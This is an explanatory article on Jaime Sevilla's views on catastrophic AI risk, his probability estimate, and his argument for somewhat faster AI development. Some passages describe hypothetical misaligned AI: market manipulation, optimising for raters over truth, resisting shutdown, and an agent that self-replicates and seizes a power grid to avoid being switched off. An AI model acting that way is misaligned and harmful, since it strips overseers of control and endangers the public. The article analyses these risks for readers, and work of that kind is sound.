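# Jaime Sevilla's views on catastrophic AI risk and safety priorities

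## Who Jaime Sevilla is and where his views are recorded

Jaime Sevilla, born in April 1996, is a Spanish researcher who studies where artificial intelligence is heading. In 2022 he co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress, and he still runs it. Sources differ on his title. His profile on Epoch AI's website, *Jaime Sevilla*, which lists work up to May 2026, gives it as Chief Executive Officer. The site's team page, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, gives it as Executive Director, and most other sources call him the director.

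Jaime Sevilla is the director of Epoch. People who fear AI and people who want it sooner both use Epoch's numbers, which is one reason his opinion of the danger attracts attention. He spent years among researchers who think AI could cause human extinction, and he helped start Epoch partly to get evidence on that question. He has since said that he became more sceptical.

### Career before Epoch

Sevilla grew up in Torrejón de Ardoz, an industrial suburb of Madrid, and took a double degree in mathematics and computer engineering at the city's Complutense University. Henshall (2024) reports in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a TIME magazine profile, that in his first year at university Sevilla gave a talk on rationality and AI at his old school. A pupil in the audience, Pablo Villalobos, later became Epoch's first volunteer. Sevilla's early work with neural networks was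 in physics and had nothing to do with risk. According to his *cv*, he spent 2018 and 2019 as an intern with a high-energy physics group, building models that filter background noise out of gamma-ray telescope data.

In 2019 he became a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. CSER's short profile, *Jaime Sevilla*, describes his past work as technological forecasting, particularly forecast aggregation, which means combining several people's probabilities into one. The choice of method matters most for rare events. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance and another gives it 0.01%, a plain average is about 5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 0.3%.

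He also wrote on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good and that has funded much AI safety work. His profile there, *Jaime Sevilla*, shows 53 posts and 219 comments, including series on aggregating forecasts and on forecasting quantum computing.

Many people in the movement are longtermists, who believe that effects on the far future, including on people not yet born, should weigh heavily in what we do now. For them, extinction is terrible mostly because of all the people who would never exist, so even a small reduction in its probability can justify a long delay. People can also worry about existential risk without being longtermists, since a catastrophe would kill people who are alive today. Someone can post on the EA Forum without holding either view, so Sevilla's background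 does not settle what he believes.

In 2020 he began a PhD in AI at the University of Aberdeen, on how to explain the conclusions of Bayesian networks (models of how the probabilities of events depend on one another). Covid restrictions kept him indoors, and he started to wonder where the field was going. In episode 37 of the AI X-risk Research Podcast (Filan, 2024), he told the interviewer, Daniel Filan, that he could find very little systematic work on the trends beyond a 2018 post by OpenAI. So he and Villalobos went through hundreds of papers in their spare time and wrote down how much computing power and data each important model had used. Sevilla paused the PhD and put out a call for volunteers. The group published its findings in early 2022 and became Epoch that April.

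*Announcing Epoch* (2022) names seven founders: Sevilla, Villalobos, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. They wanted to clarify when and how transformative AI, which would affect society as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive. Most of Epoch's early funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Sevilla lists its grants as $1.9 million in 2022 and $6.9 million in 2023.

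### The Spanish report of June 2023

Sevilla also co-founded Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("global catastrophic risks") in 2021 and served as its interim director. The group does research and policy work on how Spanish-speaking countries could manage very large risks. Its June 2023 report, *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España*, is the most formal statement on AI risk that carries his name. He is the third of its six named authors, listed as Jaime Sevilla Molina, with Epoch and CSER among his affiliations.

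The EU's coming AI regulation prompted Sevilla and his co-authors to write. Spain was preparing to test the regulation in a "sandbox", a controlled trial of about three years with selected companies, and would chair the Council of the EU while negotiators settled the final text. They sorted the risks by whether someone, or something, intends the harm. Adversarial risks come from a state, a criminal or terrorist group, or an AI system pursuing its own aims. Structural risks come from using AI on a massive scale, without anyone intending harm. They listed five structural risks: lost jobs, economic inequality, amplified bias, a public that can no longer tell good information from bad, and the handover of critical decisions to machines.

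The six authors called misaligned behaviour (competent action towards something other than what the developers intended) a plausible consequence of common practice in machine learning, and they rejected the idea that it was merely hypothetical. A program trained to make money on the stock market, for example, might manipulate the market if its designers didn't rule that out. A language model that learns from human ratings might come to aim at what its raters believe instead of the truth, and the difference would show only when the raters were wrong. A capable system with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off.

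Their nine recommendations rely on the kind of data Epoch collects. Under the first, regulators would treat the computing power used in training as a sign of what a model can do, and the systems that used the most would have to pass outside audits. The joint text doesn't show which sentences are Sevilla's, or whether he would have put each point as strongly by himself, but his signature is reasonable evidence of what he found defensible in mid-2023.

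### Three dangers to keep apart

Sevilla worries about some AI risks more than others, and much of the disagreement with him is about three of these risks.

In a violent AI takeover, AI systems seize control from humans by force or sudden subversion. Suppose a company gives an AI agent full access to its network and tells it to earn money. The agent can't earn money if someone shuts it down, so it copies itself onto thousands of outside machines and takes over a power grid's control systems to deter anyone from trying. The Spanish report mentions elements of this scenario, including self-replication across devices and unauthorised control of essential infrastructure.

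Gradual disempowerment is slower, with no single moment when power is seized. Humans lose wealth and influence as AI replaces their work. For example, an insurance company hands its claims to AI, then its pricing, then most of its management, because that is cheaper and its competitors are doing the same. Decades later, hardly anyone earns a wage. People live on what they own or what the state pays them, and their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking.

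Concentration of power means that a few people, companies or states gain lasting control over others by controlling advanced AI. The 2023 report gives nuclear fusion as an example. AI already helps physicists control the plasma inside experimental reactors. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales warned that if one developer used AI to reach cheap fusion power first and kept the benefits to itself, its technological power could threaten the rest of society.

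AI takeover, concentration of power and gradual disempowerment can overlap, but they have different causes. A takeover requires AI that escapes its makers' control. Concentration of power can happen even with AI that obeys perfectly, because the problem is whom it obeys. Ordinary competition would be enough to cause gradual disempowerment. Evidence that AI follows instructions is therefore reassuring about takeover but has little bearing on the other two. Whether those two count as existential risks depends on whether the loss is drastic and permanent, and people who discussed Sevilla's statements in 2025 disagreed about that.

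### Where he has said what

Sevilla's signed work for Epoch AI is mostly about computing power, economics and forecasts. Epoch lists ten items under his name from January 2025 to May 2026, and none is explicitly about catastrophic risk. His views on that subject appear in interviews and, above all, in short replies on X, the EA Forum and LessWrong (a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk). The main items follow, with what prompted each.

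- 2022, EA Forum: *Announcing Epoch*, which the founders wrote to introduce the organisation and find staff.
- June 2023: the Spanish report, ahead of the EU regulation and the sandbox.
- 5 June 2024, TIME: the profile by Will Henshall, on Epoch's attempt to bring some rigour to predictions about AI.
- 4 October 2024, AI X-risk Research Podcast: the long interview with Filan, who asked near the end whether Epoch's research might itself speed AI up.
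- January 2025, X and Epoch's website: a post on X about slowing AI down, in the month when OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of hard mathematics problems, came to light. On 23 January Sevilla and Besiroglu signed a clarification of OpenAI's role.
- Early 2025, LessWrong: a long reply to a user who had heard Sevilla and two colleagues on Epoch's podcast and asked whether Epoch was making AI risk better or worse.
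- April 2025, X: a thread setting out his beliefs about AI risk, with follow-up replies to questioners. It coincided with the launch of Mechanize, a company that three Epoch employees had left to found and that builds training environments for automating work.
- April 2025, EA Forum: several comments under a post about Mechanize, where readers were quoting the X thread back at him.
- 5 June 2025, Epoch's website: *What is Epoch?*, a signed essay on the organisation's mission and priorities.
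- 4 September 2025, Epoch's podcast: a conversation with his colleague Yafah Edelman on AI progress up to 2040.

Much of what Sevilla has said on the subject came in response to the Mechanize launch. In his newsletter post *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi described Mechanize as a pivot away from the founders' earlier work at an AI safety organisation, and reported that many people were not thrilled. People on the EA Forum argued about, among other things, whether Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. Sevilla was answering upset readers, some of whom had funded or defended work like his. One commenter seems to have thought that he was leaving for Mechanize too, and corrected the comment after he said he was staying at Epoch.

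A reply written under those conditions deserves less weight than a signed essay. It answers one person's question, usually within hours, and leaves out whatever that person did not ask. Any percentage in it reflects what Sevilla believed at the time, with no published model behind it. Replies also lose context when quoted. When LessWrong users later argued about whether Sevilla cared about existential risk at all, one side quoted two passages from his replies on X. Another participant looked up the post that had opened the thread, found a broader statement there, and interpreted his views differently. By that participant's count, the whole thread was ten or twenty sentences long.

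Edited sources can also contain errors. TIME first reported that the shortest forecast among Epoch's staff put very powerful AI a year away, then corrected this to a decade the next day. An essay written for Epoch is also limited as evidence of Sevilla's own views, because it has to represent the views of colleagues who disagree with one another. He is most candid in his quick replies. In the one on LessWrong, he wrote that he was sharing internal matters without clearing them with anyone, and that other managers at Epoch might not endorse what he said.

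Sevilla opens that reply by saying that he is giving a personal view as Epoch's director. He uses "I" for his opinions about risk and speed, and "we" for what Epoch publishes and why. Readers sometimes confuse his views with Epoch's. On the EA Forum in April 2025, one commenter took his X posts as a description of Epoch's company culture, and Sevilla answered that his personal views differ from those of his employees and of the company.

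He added that he had changed his mind often and that it takes time to report every change. In the LessWrong reply, he said he had drifted towards scepticism over the previous two years, so the Spanish report dates from near the start of that drift.

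## How likely he thinks catastrophe is, and which risks worry him most

In April 2025, Sevilla wrote on X that he put the probability that AI ends up being net bad for humans at 15%. In the same post, which opened his thread on AI risk, he said he was concerned about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, but not very concerned about violent AI takeover.

It's easy to misread the 15%. "Net bad for humans" covers a future in which people survive and stay in charge but are somewhat worse off than they would have been without AI. It may leave out a future in which AI runs everything and people live comfortably on the proceeds, which some researchers would call an existential catastrophe. Sevilla also gave no end date. One of his defenders on LessWrong took him to believe that existential risk is at least 15%, but that doesn't follow from what he wrote. (A figure of 1% sometimes appears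 next to the 15%. It comes from a hypothetical about delaying AI for a century, and he has never offered it as an estimate.)

### The arguments he liked in 2022

The earliest sign of his views is a LessWrong comment, probably from late 2022, in which he graded a list of arguments against AI risk after skimming it. The headings he copied match those in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Grace first laid out the case for worry in three steps. If people build superhuman AI, any given system will probably be goal-directed, meaning that it acts to bring about some outcome. The goals of such systems will probably be bad by human standards. And if most of them have bad goals, the future will probably be bad, because they will be capable enough to achieve those goals. Grace then looked for weaknesses in each step.

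Sevilla picked out eight of the counterarguments as the best. One is that companies can want AI that gets things done without ending up with a single-minded maximiser. He wasn't sure he had understood it, but he took it to mean that AI might imitate more than it optimises, and he found that moderately persuasive. Another is that an AI has little to gain from taking over the world if it cares only about finishing today's task.

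Five more come from the part of the list on whether AI could overpower humanity at all. People may refuse to trust even very capable AI systems with much power. Some tasks leave little room to outdo humans. No machine can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, for example. Intelligence may matter less in a conflict than money, allies and physical force. AI abilities may grow slowly enough for people to respond. The argument also depends on loose terms such as "control" and "power". The eighth counterargument is that the case for worry proves too much. Corporations are also goal-directed, can do things no individual can, and don't aim at human welfare, so the same reasoning seems to imply that they would have ruined us already.

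He found none of the eight arguments against the danger devastating, so in 2022 he evidently thought the case for worry had weak points but still held. That fits the Spanish report he signed in June 2023, which called misaligned behaviour plausible.

The counterarguments he liked also help explain what he said later. Most of them concern whether AI could win a conflict with humans, and few concern whether it would have bad goals. In the April 2025 post he wrote that he thinks robust alignment (getting AI systems to have the aims their developers intend) is unlikely. He was therefore fairly relaxed about violent takeover, even though he expected AI systems whose aims nobody can fully rely on. Critics who respond with more evidence of misaligned AI are arguing for something he already mostly accepts.

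### His reasons for growing more sceptical

In his LessWrong reply of early 2025, Sevilla said that he takes AI risks seriously and thinks they are worth investigating and preparing for. He said he had drifted towards scepticism because of how society had reacted to AI, his own part in several risk evaluation processes, and AI unfolding more gradually than he had expected ten years earlier. He did not expand on these reasons. A reader on the EA Forum later asked why he thought violent takeover was unlikely, but no answer is visible.

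His point about society's reaction was presumably that governments, companies and the public had responded to the dangers more quickly than people in his old circles expected. He had seen some of this himself when he helped advise Spain on the EU's regulation. If people respond to early accidents, they can fix problems before the systems become powerful enough to cause much greater harm.

People seem to respond to accidents. The EA Forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who had followed LessWrong for years and found the arguments for extinction convincing in 2022, but did little about them. The writer later adopted a more moderate view, in which AI destabilises the economy and takes jobs. An incident involving OpenAI, the model-sharing company Hugging Face and a swarm of AI agents changed that. Until then, the writer says, extinction or a serious loss of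 control in the next few years had never felt likely. One person's reaction is weak evidence about how dangerous the agents were, but it illustrates how a visible incident can make the risk feel likely to someone when years of argument had not.

Sevilla's first reason for worrying less, that society will react, has limits. A system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win would cause no early accidents to react to, and a slow loss of human influence would include no single event that alarms everyone. Awareness also doesn't guarantee action. In a LessWrong debate about gradual disempowerment, one participant gave the example of climate change, where governments have had detailed scientific warnings for decades and still haven't coordinated well enough. So society's reaction is most reassuring about clumsy, visible attempts at takeover, which may be part of why Sevilla ranks the risks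 as he does.

His second reason is harder to assess, because he named no evaluation and reported no result. He may have meant tests of what AI models can do, or exercises in which groups of forecasters estimate the risk. If he meant tests of models, a reassuring result should have changed his mind only a little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will eventually become able to seize control. If it will, the models of 2024 would still have a 90% chance of passing a safety test, because they are probably too early to be dangerous, and if it won't, they would certainly pass. After a pass, the 20% falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.80), or about 18%. Several such tests on models of the same generation would hardly reduce it further, because the models would all pass for the same reason.

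A more recent test by Sevilla's own organisation, Epoch, is less comforting (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches most users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, try this on the Firefox browser in an offline test environment. With no human input, it built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. If a Firefox user had opened one of its web pages, the attack could have read files from their computer and sent them to the attacker. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome.

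The experiment is evidence about what AI is able to do, which was the main subject of Sevilla's doubts in 2022. GLM 5.3 did what the researchers had asked, so the result is no evidence that AI would attack anyone on its own initiative. Still, someone who already expects alignment to be unreliable has more reason than most to care that a cheap, freely available model can break into computers unaided.

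Sevilla's third reason is that AI progress has looked more gradual than many people who worried about AI imagined around 2015. They pictured a single system improving itself from roughly human level to far beyond it within weeks or even days, leaving nobody time to learn from its mistakes and no rival strong enough to check it. If AI improves in steps instead, problems show up first in weaker systems, and several developers stay close to one another.

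Epoch now has better data on the question than it had when Sevilla wrote. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score. According to Bogaart and colleagues, scores have risen faster since late 2024, when AI companies began adding a reasoning feature to their models. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and higher than even the faster trend would have predicted. Sevilla gave his reason only a few months after scores began rising faster, and could not have known that the faster pace would last.

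Fast progress can still be gradual in the sense that mattered to him. The record has passed from one company to another, and the top models are close together. Epoch calculates only a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Growth in the amount of computing power added each quarter has also slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart and colleagues warn that Fable 5.2 is a single data point, though they note that AI's growing part in AI research could speed up progress further.

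Sevilla is still right that the sudden leap people feared in 2015 has not happened. But gradual progress was reassuring mainly because it seemed to leave time to notice and fix problems, and there is now less time for that than there appeared to be in early 2025. The events of 2026 have weakened this reason for reassurance more than his others.

### Concentration, and who will own the economy

In the LessWrong reply, Sevilla said he worried less about violent takeover than about concentration in AI development and how "unimproved humans" will hold on to their wealth over the very long term. By "unimproved humans", he seems to mean biological people without technological enhancement.

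Some of the usual remedies for other AI risks look worse to someone worried about concentration of power. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog essay whose author is also particularly worried about this, describes a conflict between control and distribution. To keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, a government might limit the best models to trusted users, restrict what researchers publish and discourage open models. Each step leaves fewer people with access to powerful AI. Someone who fears those few people would rather spread AI widely and make governments and AI companies disclose how they use it themselves. Its author finds no simple answer and expects neither extreme to go well. Sevilla favored distribution in April 2025.

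His worry about wealth is close to an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. Employers need workers, so they pay wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep the population reasonably content. Cultures that made their members unproductive or got them killed tended to die out.

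Once AI can do the work, all of these pressures weaken, even if no AI system seeks power. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies and its policing from machines has less reason to listen to its citizens. Harmful ideologies can spread without ruining the societies that adopt them, because the factories keep running. Losses in one area also make the others worse. People with less money have less influence over the law, and a state that needs them less is slower to protect their incomes.

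The economic part could work like this. If humans own everything at the start, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while total wealth grows by 10%, their share after *n* years is (1.05 / 1.10) to the power *n*. These growth rates are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Years | Human wealth (start = 1) | All wealth (start = 1) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 63% |
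| 25 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 31% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 117 | 10% |

After 50 years, people are more than eleven times as rich as before, but they own a tenth of total wealth. A much smaller gap in growth rates has the same effect on their share if it lasts. If human wealth grows at 9% a year and total wealth at 10%, the human share falls to a tenth after about 250 years, which is perhaps why Sevilla spoke of the very long term.

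He thinks biological humans could come to own a shrinking share of the economy through either an AI takeover or a peaceful transition to a society that AI dominates. He was commenting on an episode of Epoch's podcast in which he and two colleagues had discussed how that share might decline. In a takeover, AI systems gain control and take the assets, or change the law so that they can. In the peaceful version, AI systems are allowed to own property and save more than people do. If all capital earns 10%, people who spend half of their return see their wealth grow by 5%, while an AI owner that spends almost nothing sees its wealth grow by nearly 10%. The human share could end up the same in both versions, so whether the outcome is a catastrophe depends on other things, such as whether courts still enforce human property rights and whether people still have a say in government.

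The table assumes that some wealth goes to non-human owners, which critics of the argument reject. In the first year, total wealth rises from 100 to 110 and human wealth from 100 to 105, so a non-human owner must receive the other 5. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, questions why such an owner would exist. People will lose their wages, but by default some of them will still own the capital, and well-behaved AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to human owners and the human share stays at 100%. Even if AI systems do earn wages, companies can make more AI systems so cheaply that competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income heavily and give the money to people.

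The notes apply similar reasoning to politics. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If AI is aligned, each of them can have a truthful adviser that warns them if they are about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. On this view, most humans could well lose power, but to other humans. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* includes a guess that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

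That is a serious objection, but it relies on property rights lasting through a complete change in who does the work. *Dos Capital*, a newsletter post about wealth in a fully automated economy, questions the assumption that humans will keep all or most of the capital. A commenter on the EA Forum gave one reason to doubt it. Powerful groups often trade with weaker ones because they need their labour. If human labour is worth nothing while human land and capital are still valuable, taking the property becomes more attractive relative to trading for it. Ownership can also become a formality, as when an AI manages a fortune and the legal owner no longer understands or checks what the AI does.

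*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* then builds the strongest version of the argument it can, and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, AI is neither power-seeking nor fully aligned, and hundreds of companies compete to sell it. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and helps them get ahead of other people, so companies stop investing in honesty. People who insist on truthful AI use less of it and fall behind. This version requires AI to be only partly aligned, which is roughly what Sevilla expects, since he says alignment is unlikely to be robust. The objection is most persuasive to someone who thinks alignment will be solved, and he doesn't. But if the objection is right, his two worries largely become one, because humans as a group would keep their wealth and the remaining question would be which humans hold it.

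### How his estimate compares

The closest comparison is a February 2026 survey of leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, conducted before the Summit on Existential Security. The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

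Sevilla's 15% would fall near the bottom of that middle half, but he was estimating the chance that people end up worse off, not the chance of permanent disempowerment. Someone could accept the survey's median and still agree with him. If permanent disempowerment has a probability of 25% and would leave people worse off in three-fifths of cases, the chance of a bad outcome by that route is 15%. Several respondents made a similar distinction. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was significantly more likely, but said it would not necessarily make the future bad.

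Someone less worried than this group may also still be worried. The organisers had invited people who work on existential risk, most of whom do so because they think it is high. Estimates vary far more widely elsewhere. In an earlier forecasting tournament, experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Their answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding the highest and lowest 5% and seven people who said exactly zero.

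The survey supports Sevilla's ranking of the risks more than it supports his scepticism. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources to go towards preventing humans from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents overall leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. That lean came almost entirely from people who expected AI able to do over 90% of today's jobs to arrive after 2032. Sevilla's own timeline is also long, and in April 2025 his median date for nearly full automation of society was 2045. However, the question was about extra resources, so a respondent could think misaligned takeover was the greatest danger and still believe that enough resources already go towards preventing it.

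Someone can rank the risks as Sevilla does and still think catastrophe is much more likely than he does. In the LessWrong debate about gradual disempowerment, the participant who brought up climate change gave about 40% to gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power with the loss of democracy, and about 10% to direct takeover by scheming AI. An AI safety researcher who commented on the survey disagreed with Sevilla more directly, and put AI takeover within ten years at about 35%.

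It is unclear whether Sevilla signed either of the two best-known open letters of 2023, one calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and the other for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He does not appear to have published a new probability in 2026, so his 15% is about 20 months old. He gave it before Epoch's Firefox experiment and most of the faster progress on Epoch's index.

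## Why he favours somewhat faster AI development

Sevilla sees a 15% chance of AI turning out badly, but he would still like it to develop a little faster. In the opening post of an April 2025 thread on X, he wrote that on net he supports faster development so that people can benefit from AI earlier. He expected very significant benefits by 2030, long before his median date for nearly full automation. In January he had already called slowing AI down a mistake.

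Sevilla favours somewhat faster AI development mostly for the sake of people alive now. When the AI forecaster Eli Lifland replied to him on X, apparently to ask why it mattered how soon the benefits came, Sevilla answered, "I selfishly care about me, my friends and family benefitting from AI". He said that getting explosive economic growth from AI in 10 years rather than 20 could make a big difference to the health and wellbeing of some of his older relatives. Someone with a 4% chance of dying each year has about a 66% chance of living another 10 years and a 44% chance of living another 20.

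He also would not endanger his family, himself and the current generation to slightly reduce the chance of AI going extremely badly in the long term, and he thought it would be unfair for anyone to ask him to. He added that such a decision shouldn't be his to make unilaterally.

Sevilla was more hesitant in his earlier LessWrong reply. He favoured "slightly faster" development and was willing to accept "a certain but not unbounded amount of risk" for it, though he gave no figure for the limit. He said he felt very nervous about his position because he saw his beliefs as brittle.

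In that reply, Sevilla wrote that he would favour faster development especially if it could happen in a "less distributed way". This is puzzling, because he had just said that concentration in AI development worried him more than a violent takeover, and in April he said that he supported distributed development. He does not appear to have explained the phrase. He may have meant to write "more distributed", or have thought that a few developers would find it easier to agree on precautions. Or he may have changed his mind by April, since the LessWrong reply probably dates from late January. It responds to a complaint about Epoch's latest podcast episode, and Epoch AI's web page for the podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, lists an episode from 17 January. Zvi also quotes a post from April that places the reply three months earlier.

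### The hundred-year wait

In the April thread, Sevilla also wrote that even if someone convinced him that waiting 100 years would cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, he would not choose to wait. He would seriously consider waiting that long if it cut the risk by a factor of 100.

The two offers are almost the same. The first removes 14 percentage points of risk, and the second, which cuts the risk from 15% to 0.15%, removes 14.85. If he had calculated how much risk reduction a century's wait was worth to him, the answer would have to fall between those two figures, and nothing else he wrote is nearly that precise. He probably meant that only an enormous improvement in safety would make him consider waiting that long.

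Sevilla refused the first offer, writing that a hundred years would likely mean that everyone he knows would be dead. Safer AI in 2125 would not help them, whereas an 85% chance of a good outcome within their lifetimes would be worth a lot to them. But someone who cared only about those people would also turn down the second offer, and even a wait that removed the risk entirely. Sevilla's willingness to consider the second offer suggests that he gives at least some weight to people who will live later.

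A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that many of today's babies might still be alive in 100 years, so not everyone now living would miss their chance because of the wait. Sevilla said he did not think we face this choice, or are likely to.

### What a five-year delay would cost

Critics of faster development usually have shorter delays in mind. One LessWrong commenter, arguing with a supporter of acceleration other than Sevilla, said a well-timed pause of five years or less could easily cut the risk by a huge amount.

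Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that advanced AI kills everyone if companies build it as soon as they can, and that a five-year delay would lower this to 19%. Suppose also that if all goes well, AI soon cures most diseases and stops people ageing. To benefit, a person has to live through any delay and then survive the arrival of AI.

Without the delay, everyone has an 80% chance. With it, an elderly relative with a 4% yearly death rate has about an 18% chance of dying before AI arrives, so their overall chance falls to 66%. A young adult with a 0.1% yearly death rate has only a 0.5% chance of dying during the delay, and their overall chance rises slightly, to 80.6%. The last column of the table gives the reduction in AI risk needed to offset the five-year delay.

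| | Yearly chance of dying | Chance of dying during the delay | Reduction in AI risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adult | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points |
| Middle-aged adult | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| Elderly relative | 4% | 18% | 18 points |

Sevilla was about 29 when he wrote the thread, which puts him near the top row. On these numbers, his own survival is a weak reason to want the delay. His concern for older relatives is what favours speed, so "selfishly" is a slightly misleading word for his argument.

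The size of the risk matters as much as age. Even the elderly relative should want the delay if it cut the risk from 50% to 25%, because their chance of benefiting would rise from 50% to 61%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since worked out this kind of reasoning in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. People who oppose the operation because it might kill the patient forget that the patient is dying anyway. In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). With it, they might have the death rates of healthy 20-year-olds indefinitely and live another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it now raises life expectancy as long as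 (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom also assumes in this calculation that the only alternative is never to build superintelligence. When he allows for waiting while safety research continues, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. People who dislike risking their lives, or who care less about distant years, should generally wait longer, although the latter may want AI sooner if it would improve their quality of life enough.

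Using Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people would die during the illustration's five-year delay. Of the 8.2 billion people now alive, an expected 6.56 billion would get the benefits without the delay, compared with 6.39 billion if the delay reduced risk by one percentage point. For living people as a whole, the delay would have to reduce risk by a little over three percentage points to be worthwhile. This calculation is somewhat biased towards speed, because it assumes that AI would otherwise have saved everyone who died in those five years.

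Giving weight to future people can easily reverse the result. Because of the delay, an expected 170 million people alive today would miss their chance to benefit. If humanity's survival would also allow 17 billion future people to exist, and they count equally, one percentage point of risk equals an expected 170 million of their lives, which balances the loss from delay. Seventeen billion is only about twice the current population, and longtermists expect far more future people. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be justified from a longtermist perspective, which he leaves for later work.

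Much therefore depends on how much each year of delay would improve safety. The LessWrong commenter who favoured a short pause thought that delaying wildly superhuman AI by about ten years would probably be worthwhile, even for someone who required each year of delay to cut extinction risk by at least one percentage point. During that time, people could use closely controlled AI systems roughly as capable as top human experts, which might already prevent many deaths. The other side of that exchange doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would do much for safety. Sevilla seems closer to this view. One of his defenders on LessWrong said Sevilla was sincerely unsure whether a substantial pause would reduce existential risk at all.

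He also has a political reason to distrust some ways of slowing AI down. In April he opposed export controls and said that AI should be treated as a general-purpose technology, because he thought things would go better if people adopted it gradually than if a small group controlled it as a strategic asset. Bostrom lists similar dangers among the ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that exempted national security could move AI work into the military, and enforcing one could require a control apparatus that pushes society towards totalitarianism. Someone whose main worries include concentration of power would count these dangers against a pause, in addition to the delay.

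Which stage of development goes faster also matters. In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research speeds up once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly, and it is often best to build the system quickly and then delay its wide release for some months or a few years. Sevilla doesn't distinguish building from release when he says "slightly faster", so he could support such a pause without contradicting himself.

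Because Sevilla expects superintelligence to be far off, faster development looks safer to him than it would to someone who expects it soon. Zvi made this point about the founders of Mechanize, whose launch prompted the April thread and who also expected superintelligence no earlier than about 2045. If they are right, automating ordinary work sooner mostly gives people useful tools sooner, but if superintelligence is near, it leaves less time to prepare.

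### The dispute over friends and family

On the EA Forum, many objections were about Sevilla's motives. One commenter quoted the "selfishly" post as an admission about why he supported Mechanize. Sevilla replied that wanting the people close to him to benefit from AI did not mean he worked at Epoch for selfish reasons. He had turned down opportunities to join major AI labs because he thought his work at Epoch did more good. He called putting his loved ones first normal and reasonable, and was frustrated that people expected him to pretend he didn't. He said he cared about broader impacts too.

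A critic answered that nobody wanted him to pretend. They were disappointed that he held those values at all, because effective altruism asks people to give everyone's welfare equal weight. Another commenter said they had never seen anyone in the movement demand that people care no more about their own family than about strangers. The critic then quoted a published definition of effective altruism that gives everyone's interests equal weight, wherever and whenever they live. That definition counts against Sevilla if it covers every preference a person has, but most people in the movement seem to apply it only to the part of their life they devote to doing good, and on that reading he can love his parents more than strangers without violating it.

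A more careful objection was that Sevilla's job may carry a duty of impartiality, because work on AI may impose serious risks on people who never agreed to them. In the same way, a politician can favour their mother in private life but shouldn't give her interests extra weight when voting on a law. A defender replied that nothing Epoch does could help Sevilla's relatives in particular, since they would benefit only if AI went well, and then everybody else would too. The defender added that politicians often say they want a better world for their children without being accused of a conflict of interest.

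The first commenter accepted this but pointed out that how fast people should want AI to develop depends partly on their age. Someone over about 50 might reasonably accept more risk than the population as a whole, so a person who thinks mainly of their ageing parents could wrongly favour the old. A parent of small children whose own parents had died could wrongly favour the young. The defender thought this argument was too clever, since by the same reasoning it would be wrong for a politician to want a better world for their children.

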